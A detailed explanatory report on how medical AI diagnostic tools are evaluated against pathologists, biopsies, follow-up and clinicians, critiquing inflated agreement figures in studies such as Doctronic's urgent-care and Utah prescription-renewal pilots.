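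*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports a study in which dermatologists examined magnified skin images that several AI models had misclassified. The dermatologists' agreement with the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.08 on these images and 0.61 on a comparison set. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters, was also lower, at 0.28 compared with 0.46. If AI models tend to fail on the images that divide dermatologists, removing those images from a test will remove many of the models' errors.

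Evaluations of laboratory tests also leave out borderline cases. MeMed BV is a blood test that helps doctors tell bacterial infections from viral ones. It gives a score from 0 to 100, and scores between 35 and 65 are equivocal. A 2026 review, *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, found that all but three of its studies had excluded patients with equivocal scores, patients whose diagnosis the experts could not settle, or both. The reviewers warned that this may make the test look better than it is.

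Reporting clear cases separately, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend, is reasonable because a tool that fails on them has made a definite mistake. Researchers should then also report a result for the divided cases, such as whether the tool reported low confidence or whether its answers fell within the range of the specialists' answers. At a minimum, they should say how many cases they dropped, so that readers can work out the possible effect. Suppose a program is right on 90% of the 1,556 lung nodules left after the 2021 study's exclusions. Its accuracy on all 2,505 could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, depending on how it does on the 949 excluded nodules. If it gets half of those right, its overall accuracy is 75%.

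## Biopsy, follow-up and patient outcomes as the reference standard

A biopsy can reveal cancers that a whole panel of radiologists missed, as the lung cancer experiment showed. But a pathologist has to interpret the tissue under a microscope, and on some lesions pathologists disagree at least as often as radiologists do.

### How often pathologists agree

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 115 pathologists in eight US states. Each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240, working from one slide per biopsy. The reference standard was the consensus of three internationally recognised breast pathologists, who had first judged every slide independently. The diagnoses fell into four categories, including atypia (abnormal cells) and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancer-like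 cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Gave a milder diagnosis | Gave a more serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |

Overall, the pathologists' diagnoses matched the expert panel's consensus 75.3% of the time. Before they met, the panel's three experts were unanimous on 180 of the 240 biopsies, and their separate diagnoses of atypia matched their later consensus 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than the other pathologists' do.

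AI developers often reduce these categories to "cancer" and "not cancer", and the label's reliability depends on where they put DCIS. If DCIS counts as cancer, the 115 pathologists had a sensitivity and specificity of about 90% each against the panel, calculated from the study's counts. If only invasive cancer counts, their sensitivity was 96% and their specificity 99%.

The researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS, so agreement would be higher on an ordinary mix of biopsies. The pathologists also couldn't ask for more slides or a second opinion, as they could at work.

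Pathologists disagree even more about skin biopsies. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) gave 187 pathologists 48 biopsies each, again from a pool of 240, and compared their answers with the consensus of three experts. The study sorted diagnoses into five classes, each with a suggested treatment. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists reread the same slides without being told they had already diagnosed them.

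| Class | Example | Suggested treatment | Agreement with the panel | Same class on rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | None | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately atypical mole | Remove with a margin under 5 mm | 25% | 35% |
| III | Melanoma in situ (confined to the top layer of skin) | Margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm | 43% | 63% |
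| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm, perhaps further treatment | 72% | 83% |

The last two columns can't be compared directly, because the second-to-last sorts slides by the panel's class and the last by the pathologist's own first answer. The figures in both are lowest in the middle classes, where a difference of one class changes how much skin a surgeon removes. Disagreement in classes II to IV stayed above 40% when the participants' most common answer replaced the panel's diagnosis.

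Overall agreement on the test slides was 52%. Elmore and colleagues then reweighted the results to match ordinary practice, in which 83% of such biopsies are class I, and estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. This estimate is high mostly because of harmless moles. A panel would confirm only 26% of class II diagnoses and 35% of class III diagnoses. By the study's figures, for every 10,000 biopsies, a panel would change about 58 diagnoses from invasive melanoma to class I or II, and about 46 from those two classes to invasive melanoma.

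Even expert pathologists disagree. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies et al., 2025), eight expert pathologists diagnosed 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 424 lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 whose final label was non-invasive melanoma. No diagnosis had a majority for 72 lesions, so the most experienced pathologist chose the label. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, and labeled 37 of the 72 as invasive melanoma. The researchers published the collection for others, including AI developers, so one pathologist's habits may influence the tools trained on it.

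Pathologists can also disagree about a tumour's features after settling the diagnosis. In *Interobserver Variability in the Histopathological Evaluation of Melanoma*, Sanz-Motilva, Martorell and colleagues (2025) had two groups of readers in Spain examine 60 consecutive melanomas, of which 55 were usable. Cohen's kappa averaged about 0.5 across the microscopic features they recorded. It was 0.8 for whether the tumour had a polyp-like shape, 0.3 for dead tissue and 0.2 for variation in the cells' size and shape. The study did not measure agreement on whether a lesion is melanoma, because every case already had that diagnosis. The results matter for tools that report such features, because a tool cannot match a standard that readers apply inconsistently.

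### Overdiagnosis

Even if pathologists always agreed, their label might not be the one patients need. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, set out this argument in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Adewole Adamson is a dermatologist, and H. Gilbert Welch studies the effects of screening. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Developers train a tool on images that pathologists have labelled "cancer" or "not cancer".
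2. Pathologists decide this from how the cells and the surrounding tissue look at one moment. Patients want to know whether the tumour will cause symptoms or death if nobody treats it.
3. Some lesions that meet the pathologist's definition would never have done so.
4. A tool that learns the labels learns to find these lesions too, and a test against the same labels counts each one as a success.
5. Fast, cheap tools that notice subtle abnormalities lead to more biopsies, and so to more diagnoses of harmless lesions.

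*Preventing overdiagnosis* defines overdiagnosis, in the narrow sense, as diagnosing people without symptoms with a disease that would never have caused them symptoms or early death. It differs from a false positive, which further tests can reveal as a mistake, because an overdiagnosed lesion does meet the definition of the disease. It therefore counts as a true positive in a two-by-two table. *Lost in digitization*, a review of 12 studies in which pathologists read slides on a screen, found that none reported the degree of overdiagnosis.

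This can change a tool's score substantially. Suppose that, among 1,000 people at a screening clinic, 10 have a cancer that will harm them and 5 have one that never will. Tool A finds 9 of the harmful cancers and none of the harmless ones, while Tool B finds 8 of the harmful cancers and all 5 harmless ones.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for what pathologists call cancer | 60% | 87% |
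| Sensitivity for cancers that will do harm | 90% | 80% |

A developer using pathologists' labels would choose tool B. Those labels don't separate the two kinds of cancer, so nobody could use them to train tool A. Adamson and Welch expect AI diagnoses of early cancer to be more consistent than human ones, but they warn, in a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, that the diagnoses "won’t necessarily be closer to the truth".

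Pathologists' labels may also be shifting towards more serious diagnoses. According to the medical news site the limbic, two studies found that pathologists had become more likely to call the same kinds of skin lesion malignant. MDedge's *Specialty-trained pathologists more likely to make higher-grade diagnoses for melanocytic lesions* reports that specialists in skin pathology give more severe diagnoses than general pathologists. The researchers thought this could contribute to overdiagnosis. If so, a developer who hires specialists to improve the labels may end up with a tool that overdiagnoses more.

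#### The case for keeping pathologists' labels

Doctors choose treatments by the pathologist's category, so a tool that used different categories would be hard to act on. According to an editorial on the 2015 breast study, quoted in CLP Magazine, breast tissue varies continuously from normal to invasive cancer, but prescribing treatment "requires categorization into specific diagnoses".

This is a good defence of tools that help pathologists read slides, because the patient has already had the biopsy and her doctor needs a diagnosis that treatment guidelines use. It is weaker for tools used to decide who gets a biopsy, because they can increase the number of people brought into medical care for a harmless lesion.

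#### An intermediate category

Adamson and Welch propose keeping pathologists' labels but adding a third category. A diverse panel of pathologists would judge each biopsy, and developers would train the tool to recognise three groups: lesions that everyone on the panel calls cancer, lesions that no one calls cancer, and lesions on which the panel disagrees. Doctors and patients could then consider less invasive treatment for the third group.

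The size of the third group would depend on how many pathologists are on the panel. If each pathologist has a 90% chance of calling a certain kind of lesion cancer, independently of the others, a panel of three will disagree on 27% of such lesions and a panel of eight on 57%. Developers would therefore need to fix the number of pathologists before they could compare tools.

Katz, O'Brien and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* that, with ordinary labels, an algorithm learns equally from two cases in the same class, even if one was obvious and the other was very hard to classify. Nine pathologists judged 217 lesions removed because of suspected melanoma and rated their own confidence from 1 (highest) to 5. The average rating was 1.2 for lesions that most of them considered harmless and 1.8 for the class containing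 moderately atypical moles, where they also agreed least. Pathologists seem to have some idea of which cases are hard, so recording their confidence might be a cheaper way to identify an intermediate group than convening a large panel.

In a Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch suggest that patients can be more optimistic about an early cancer if pathologists disagreed about it. This is plausible, but the article gives no data. Testing it would mean leaving some disputed lesions in place and waiting, but doctors usually remove them.

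### When only flagged patients have a biopsy

Doctors don't biopsy people who seem healthy, so biopsy results exist mainly for patients whom a test or a doctor has already flagged. This distorts a tool's measured accuracy, a problem epidemiologists call verification bias.

In the clinic example that introduced the two-by-two table, the tool flagged 80 ill people and 90 healthy ones, and cleared 20 ill people and 810 healthy ones. Suppose a biopsy is always right, but only the 170 flagged patients have one. The researchers then don't know which of the other 830 are ill. The table shows what they would report under different approaches.

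| Approach | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 80% | 90% |
| Count only the 170 flagged patients | 100% | 0% |
| Assume that the 830 others are healthy | 100% | 90.2% |
| Also biopsy a random tenth of the 830, and count everyone biopsied once | 97.6% | 47.4% |
| The same, but count each cleared patient ten times | 80% | 90% |

The third row is the most misleading because its figures look reasonable and its specificity is nearly correct, even though the 20 missed patients are counted as true negatives. The positive predictive value, 47%, is correct in every row because it depends only on flagged patients.

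The adjustment in the last row works because each of the 83 people given an extra biopsy represents ten people, so the two found to be ill represent 20. The FDA's suggestion to apply the reference standard to a random subset relies on this kind of adjustment. A precise estimate needs many biopsies. With two ill people out of 83, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 5 to 70, so the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%.

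The subset also has to be random. If doctors chose the 83 because of their symptoms and ten turned out to be ill, the same calculation would give 100 missed patients instead of 20, and a sensitivity of 44%.

Studies that run a new tool on old scans can favor the radiologist who first read them, because that radiologist decided who had a biopsy. Suppose the radiologist found 70 of 100 cancers and the tool finds 80, of which 60 are the same. The records contain only the radiologist's 70, so the radiologist appears to have a sensitivity of 100% and the tool 86%. The tool's other 20 cancers count as false alarms. If everyone flagged by either of them had a biopsy, the records would show 90 cancers, and the sensitivities would be 78% and 89%. Both figures are still too high, but they correctly show that the tool is more sensitive.

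### Following patients over time

Researchers can find some of the missed cases by following patients after the test. In breast screening, they count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round is due. Each may be a tumour that the screening missed or one that grew afterwards. A longer follow-up finds more of the slow-growing tumours, but it also includes more tumours that were not there on the day of the test.

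A tool also appears more sensitive when patients whose disease it missed move away or change hospitals before the clinic can find the error. If the clinic in the example follows up its 830 cleared patients and loses a quarter of them at random, it will find 15 of the 20 missed cases and calculate a sensitivity of 84%. If people who become ill are more likely to seek care elsewhere, and the clinic loses half of the missed cases, the figure rises to 89%.

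Follow-up tests a tool's negative results much better than its positive ones, because treatment can prevent the outcome the tool predicted. If a tool flags 100 atypical moles and surgeons remove them all, nobody will develop melanoma from those moles, whether 30 of them would have become dangerous or none would. Death rates are a less direct measure of diagnostic accuracy, because they also depend on how well the treatment works.

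### The MASAI trial

Randomised trials deal with several of these problems by comparing two groups of similar people. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women (HealthDay, 2026) to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, a program sent each scan to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas (The ASCO Post).

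*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the study's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over about two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
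| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, but it doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers, since the difference could be due to chance. Earlier analyses, reported by The ASCO Post, found that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers without more false positives.

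The gain in sensitivity is less straightforward than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and the published rates imply roughly these numbers:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Some of these were probably tumours that AI found early and that would otherwise have appeared after the two years. Others may have been overdiagnosed. With the other group's total of 355 cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would be (355 − 82) / 355, or 77%. By that measure, fewer interval cancers account for less than half of the seven-point gain.

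The gain held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which makes it less likely that the extra cases are mostly DCIS. The next screening rounds could better show whether the extra tumours would have been found later without AI. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds, and the totals should converge. If many would never have been found, most of the gap should remain.

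MASAI's main result is the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, so a program that disagreed with radiologists could still do well if it lowered that rate. The trial tested a whole screening workflow, however, so its results don't show how accurate the program would be alone.

### Several meanings of "right"

The same tool can be judged differently depending on whether it is compared with biopsy, follow-up or specialists' opinions. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that correctness in medical AI has several parts, and illustrates them with multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. The diagnosis requires, among other things, that plasma cells make up at least 10% of the cells in the marrow. There is no sharp line between normal and abnormal cells, and experienced haematologists can disagree about which ones to count.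 If a sample of 500 cells has 47 clear plasma cells and six doubtful ones, the figure is 9.4% without the doubtful cells and 10.6% with them.

In one sense, a program is right if it matches the professional standard for naming cells. Gitau says that 94% accuracy against labels based on that standard doesn't mean the program matches clinical reality 94% of the time. A program should also express appropriate uncertainty. If it gives a cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell but reports only "plasma cell", it leaves out uncertainty that could affect whether somebody starts chemotherapy. Gitau would let the program decline to classify such cells and refer them to a specialist.

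Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because plasma cells may be only 1% to 15% of a sample. Gitau argues that a program can't be right in practice if busy pathologists stop checking its answers.

The paper is a philosophical argument, and its evidence that readers disagree comes from the 2015 breast-biopsy study, not from data on bone marrow. Gitau also describes correctness, in the first sense, as consistency with a professional standard that can change, rather than as a match with reality independent of anyone's judgement. That is reasonable for deciding which cells to call plasma cells. But whether a patient with 9.4% plasma cells later develops bone damage doesn't depend on how haematologists classify cells, so following such patients could show that the 10% threshold is in the wrong place.

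## Agreement when the specialist has seen the tool's answer or only disagreements are reviewed

A concordance rate is easiest to interpret when the specialist judged each case without seeing the tool's answer and the researchers checked the matches as carefully as the mismatches. Some studies meet neither condition. Researchers can raise the rate without improving the tool by showing the specialist the tool's answer first, by defining a match loosely, or by re-examining only the mismatches and recounting the matches. Statisticians call the last practice discrepant resolution.

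### The Doctronic study

One example is a company study published in July 2025, *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, in which Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues tested Doctronic, a system of more than 100 cooperating AI agents that interviews patients by text chat. The chats lasted a median of 8.4 minutes. After each one, the system writes a note with the patient's history, at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment.

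The researchers took 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient chatted with the system and then had a video appointment with a board-certified clinician, who wrote a separate note. GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, then compared the two notes from each visit. All the researchers own shares in Doctronic.

### Reading the tool's notes first

The clinicians received the AI's note before they spoke to the patient, and could use as much of it as they liked. In all four pairs of notes that the paper prints, the clinician's note refers to the "intake", apparently the AI's interview, for part of the patient's history. In one, for a woman with a sore throat, the clinician's plan reads "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient". The judge was comparing the AI's plan with a note partly based on it.

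How far this raises agreement depends on how often clinicians give up their own view. If a clinician working alone would agree with the AI in a share *a* of cases, and adopts the AI's diagnosis in a share *f* of the others, then

observed agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

The first diagnoses matched in 81% of visits. That figure is compatible with quite different rates of independent agreement:

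| Share of would-be disagreements in which the clinician adopts the AI's diagnosis | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement if the clinician had not seen the AI's note | 81% | 79% | 75% | 62% |

Agreement can rise while diagnosis gets worse. Suppose a clinician working alone correctly diagnoses 85 of 100 patients and a tool correctly diagnoses 75. They agree on 70 patients. Of the other 30, the clinician is right in 17, the tool is right in seven, and both are wrong in six. If the clinician instead reads the tool's answer first and adopts it in a random half of those 30 cases, agreement rises from 70% to 85%. The tool still correctly diagnoses 75 patients, but the clinician now correctly diagnoses only 80 on average.

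The AI's note can affect a clinician's diagnosis even if the clinician doesn't defer to the AI. If a patient forgets to mention a symptom in the chat and the clinician relies on the written history, the AI and the clinician may miss the same diagnosis.

On the other hand, the clinicians could ask further questions, which may have lowered agreement. The woman with the sore throat told her clinician that her daughter had just been diagnosed with strep throat, a bacterial infection. The AI's note doesn't mention the daughter and puts a viral infection first. The clinician and the AI disagreed at least partly because they had different information.

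Hayat and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They recommend testing clinicians who have not seen the AI's note. A company could do this by withholding the note in a random half of visits. With 250 visits in each half, a study would have a good chance of detecting a gap of about ten percentage points.

### What counts as a match

Clinicians write diagnoses in their own words, so someone has to decide whether "viral infection" and "viral pharyngitis" (a sore throat caused by a virus) are the same answer. In the Doctronic study, four questions about the same 500 pairs of notes produced very different figures:

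| What GPT-4 compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Are the treatment plans compatible? | 496 of 500 (99.2%) |
| Does any of the AI's top four diagnoses match the clinician's? | 477 of 500 (95.4%) |
| Do the first diagnoses match? | 405 of 500 (81%) |
| How similar a picture of the patient do the notes give, from 0 to 10? | 6.1 on average |

The rule for diagnoses was loose even for the first choice. The researchers' published instructions told GPT-4 to count two diagnoses as consistent if one was a subtype of the other, such as "lower back pain" and "sciatica", or if one was related to the other or a complication of it, such as "leg swelling" and "DVT". DVT, or deep vein thrombosis, is a blood clot that can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. Leg swelling is a symptom with many causes, most of them less dangerous, so a clinician who wrote "leg swelling" may not have considered a clot.

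The same instructions say that diagnoses leading to fundamentally different treatment are inconsistent, so GPT-4 had to choose between two rules in a case like this. Its choices are hard to predict. For one patient with pain in her side, the AI's first diagnosis was kidney stones, and the clinician wrote only "flank pain". GPT-4 ruled that the first diagnoses didn't match, although kidney stones can cause flank pain much as a clot can cause a swollen leg.

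Counting any of four diagnoses makes a match even easier. The paper's appendix lists the AI's main diagnosis for most of the visits, and the most common was some form of sinusitis, with 54 visits. If the clinicians' diagnoses had the same distribution, a program that answered "sinusitis" for everyone would match in about 11% of visits. A program that gave every patient the same four answers (sinusitis, influenza, bronchitis and a viral cold) would match in about 24%, more than twice as many, without using any information about the patient. Doctronic's 95.4% is far above that, so its list clearly reflects the individual patient.

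The rule for treatment plans was the loosest. GPT-4 was told to count two plans as compatible if one contained everything in the other plus more, or if one was a single phrase and the other was longer but took a similar approach. It could also do so if only one plan called for a test before treatment. For the sore throat, the AI advised a strep test and an antibiotic if the test was positive, while the clinician planned to treat for strep straight away. GPT-4 rated the plans compatible.

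GPT-4 judged that the first diagnoses differed in 95 visits but found incompatible plans in only four of all 500, so it accepted the plans in at least 91 of the 95 visits where it had rejected the diagnoses. Some of this is reasonable, because many urgent-care illnesses need the same rest and painkillers. The AI's main diagnosis was a cold, influenza, a sore throat, sinusitis, bronchitis or COVID-19 in at least 145 of the 500 patients. But the rule could still be so loose that GPT-4 would accept almost any pair of notes, and the study didn't test this. A simple test would be to pair each AI note with the clinician's note for a different patient and ask GPT-4 the same question. If it called 60% of those plans compatible, a score of 99.2% would mean much less than if it called 5% compatible.

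Agreement looks weaker on the similarity score. The instructions describe scores from 4 to 6 as moderate differences in emphasis, phrasing or symptoms, and scores from 7 to 9 as close clinical alignment, so the average pair was near the top of the moderate range. The score probably understates how often the AI and the clinicians agreed on the illness, because it also reflects how the notes are written, and the AI's notes usually covered more possibilities.

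Doctronic chose the highest of these figures to give regulators. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company told the state that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. Officials could not have known from that number alone that the first diagnoses differed in about one visit in five.

### Reviewing only the mismatches

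In discrepant resolution, a second expert or a better test rechecks only the cases where the tool and the specialist disagree, since one of them may have made a mistake. This can show which one was wrong, but it misses cases where they agree and are both wrong.

FDA's example with 220 people shows the size of the effect. The new test and the older one disagreed on nine people and were both wrong about another seven. Suppose researchers had checked only the nine disagreements, using a perfect reference standard, and assumed that every agreement was correct:

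| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the older test, before any review | 90.9% | 97.2% |
| After a perfect review of the nine disagreements | 97.8% | 100% |
| True accuracy of the new test | 86.3% | 99.4% |

The first row gives positive and negative percent agreement. The review was free of error, but it moved the estimated sensitivity further from the truth because the six ill people whom both tests missed still count as healthy. In its guidance, FDA advises companies not to estimate sensitivity, specificity or agreement from data they have altered in this way.

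Doctronic's researchers also sent only mismatches for human review. One board-certified physician read the pairs in which GPT-4 had found different first diagnoses. The paper gives 97 such pairs, although 405 matches out of 500 would leave 95. The physician reached these verdicts:

| Physician's verdict | Visits |
|---|---|
| Same diagnosis in different words | 36 |
| AI's note better | 35 |
| Clinician's note better | 9 |
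| Impossible to decide | 17 |

Adding the 36 to the 405 matches gives 441 of 500, or 88%. A more generous count that also treated the 35 visits where the AI's note was better as successes would give 95%. To their credit, Hayat and colleagues kept 81% as their headline figure. However, their abstract describes the diagnoses as equivalent in all the cases where neither side was better, including the 17 that the physician could not decide.

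The recount to 88% is one-sided because the physician looked for pairs that GPT-4 had wrongly called different, but not for pairs it had wrongly called the same. If 36 of the 405 matches, or about one in 11, were wrong, like "leg swelling" and "DVT", the errors would cancel out and the rate would still be 81%. People checked some randomly selected pairs while the researchers were developing the instructions, but the paper gives no error rate from that check.

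The physician was not blinded either. The AI's notes had such a consistent style that the reviewer could recognise them after a few pairs, so the researchers stopped trying to hide the source. GPT-4 probably had the same clues, since it read the same notes. Its instructions for the similarity score also stated that Doctronic had written one of them, although the researchers describe GPT-4 as a blinded judge. Knowing the source matters most when judging whose note was better. The study's claim that the AI sometimes outperformed clinicians relies on 44 visits. One person, who knew which notes came from the AI, judged the AI's note better in 35 of them and the clinician's better in 9.

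The same formula gives the general effect, with *f* now the share of mismatches that the review turns into matches. Agreement can't fall, whatever the reviewer decides. The Manipal tumour board re-reviewed Watson for Oncology in this way, raising concordance from 73% to 93%.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's AI also renews prescriptions in Utah, where a pilot programme began in January 2026. The AI decides whether a patient can continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed or whether a physician should look at the request, which is a different task from diagnosis. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical licensing board that a licensed physician reviews every refill in the first phase.

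In May 2026, Utah published the results of the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations and 69% of the escalations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians who did not accept a renewal wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They thought the AI had been too cautious when they disagreed with an escalation.

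If "too cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, the results for every 100 requests are:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalates | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

Overall agreement is 65.5 + 19.3, or about 85%. If the AI's and physicians' answers were unrelated but had the same totals, they would agree 60.6% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or 0.61. The second column matters more for safety than either figure. Physicians wanted more information in 25.8 of every 100 requests, and the AI had recommended renewal in 6.5 of those, or about a quarter.

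#### How 91% became 97%

The first physician accepted 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, and a second physician reviewed the rest. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the AI's recommendations, so the second physician agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the cases the first had refused (6 of the 9 percentage points).

Nobody asked for a second opinion on the approvals. If the two physicians apply the same standards, which of them reads a case first should make no difference. The second would then refuse about as many of the first one's approvals as the other way round, or roughly 6 in every 100 recommendations:

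| Two physicians reading every recommendation | Share |
|---|---|
| Both approve | 85% |
| Only one approves | 12% |
| Neither approves | 3% |

The 97% is the sum of the first two rows. Requiring both physicians to approve would give 85% for the same doctors and cases, and the average physician's approval rate would be 91% under either rule. Fierce Healthcare attributes the increase to expected disagreement between reviewers, probably correctly. But such disagreement affects approvals as much as refusals, and the pilot counted it only where it raised the AI's approval rate.

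The recount also makes the problem in the second column look much smaller. If the 97% replaced the 91%, the AI would appear to have escalated 90% of the requests that needed more information, instead of 75%. *Doc in a Box* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reported only the 97%, though it explained that this meant agreement with at least one of two physicians.

#### What the physicians could see

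The reviewers worked for Doctronic and already knew the AI had recommended a renewal. In a letter to the licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026) warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. The College argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use without supervision.

The physicians also used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the AI checks a national record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed, which does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, recent diagnoses or notes from hospital visits. For instance, whether a patient should take metformin, a common diabetes drug, depends partly on kidney function. If a patient's kidneys have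 deteriorated without the patient knowing, the AI may recommend a renewal and the physician may approve it, and the case will count as an agreement.

The state has reduced this risk by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the head of the licensing board, Alan Smith, told reporters that the list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In its May memorandum, the office had already proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before renewing these drugs.

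The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and clinicians as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are reassuring about the disagreements, but they can't cover cases in which the AI and the physician both overlooked something.

#### Sample size and thresholds

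Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, a rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 95%. The reports also differ on how many cases physicians will review before the AI works alone. Becker's Hospital Review gives 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, gives 250 patients in real time and another 1,000 afterwards. The State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, list an independent evaluation and outside validation of the reported data among the steps under way.

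The rules for counting agreement will matter more if agreement decides when a company can stop using physicians. For a separate pilot with the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. That allows four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short. But if a third physician reviewed the remaining refusals and also reversed two thirds of them, the 97% would rise to 99% without any change to the AI. Such a threshold needs a rule for how many physicians review a refusal and whose answer counts.

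### Scoring both answers for every visit

Adjudicators can avoid the one-sided recount by judging both the tool's and the clinician's answers in every case, including those where the two agree. A 2025 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* did this with an AI system from the company K Health at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. Hayat and colleagues summarise its results.

K Health's system chatted with patients before a video visit and used their symptoms and health records to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. In a study of 461 adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, the AI's recommendations matched the clinician's in only 56.8% of visits. But expert adjudicators rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the clinicians' in 67.1%.

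The AI and the clinician differed in 43% of visits. The ratings show that the AI's recommendation was optimal in at least 20 of those 43 percentage points, or nearly half of the mismatches, even if every matching recommendation was optimal. Reporting only the match rate would have made all the mismatches look like AI errors. Rating the matches can also reveal shared mistakes, such as when the AI and the clinician both recommend an antibiotic for a virus.

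Both studies compared advice on managing patients in virtual urgent care, and the Doctronic figure most comparable to K Health's 56.8% is the 99.2% for compatible plans. The 42-point gap probably comes more from how the studies defined a match than from the quality of the advice, so it doesn't show that K Health's system is worse. The adjudicators' ratings are better evidence, though they are still expert opinions and don't show which patients got better.

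### Checking a sample of the matches

One reasonable argument for re-reviewing mismatches is that some are only differences in wording. In the Doctronic study, more than a third of the mismatches were of this kind, often because the clinician had written something vague. Counting them as errors would have understated agreement. Expert time is also expensive, and experts are most likely to find problems among the mismatches.

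This defence works best when the rule for a match is strict. If a match requires nearly identical wording, few matches will be false, and most of the errors will be among the mismatches. If a symptom can count as a match for a disease, false matches become more likely, and reviewing only the mismatches corrects the errors there but misses the false matches, which are the larger problem.

Researchers can keep the benefit of re-review by also checking a random sample of the matches, in the same way that a random subset of biopsies can correct for patients whom a tool has cleared. For the Doctronic study, this could work as follows:

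1. Draw 100 of the 405 matches at random and mix them with the 95 mismatches.
2. Copy out the diagnoses in one plain format, so that the reviewer can't tell which came from the AI or how GPT-4 ruled.
3. Have two physicians decide independently whether each pair is the same diagnosis.
4. Multiply the false matches in the sample by 4.05, because each sampled pair stands for about four.

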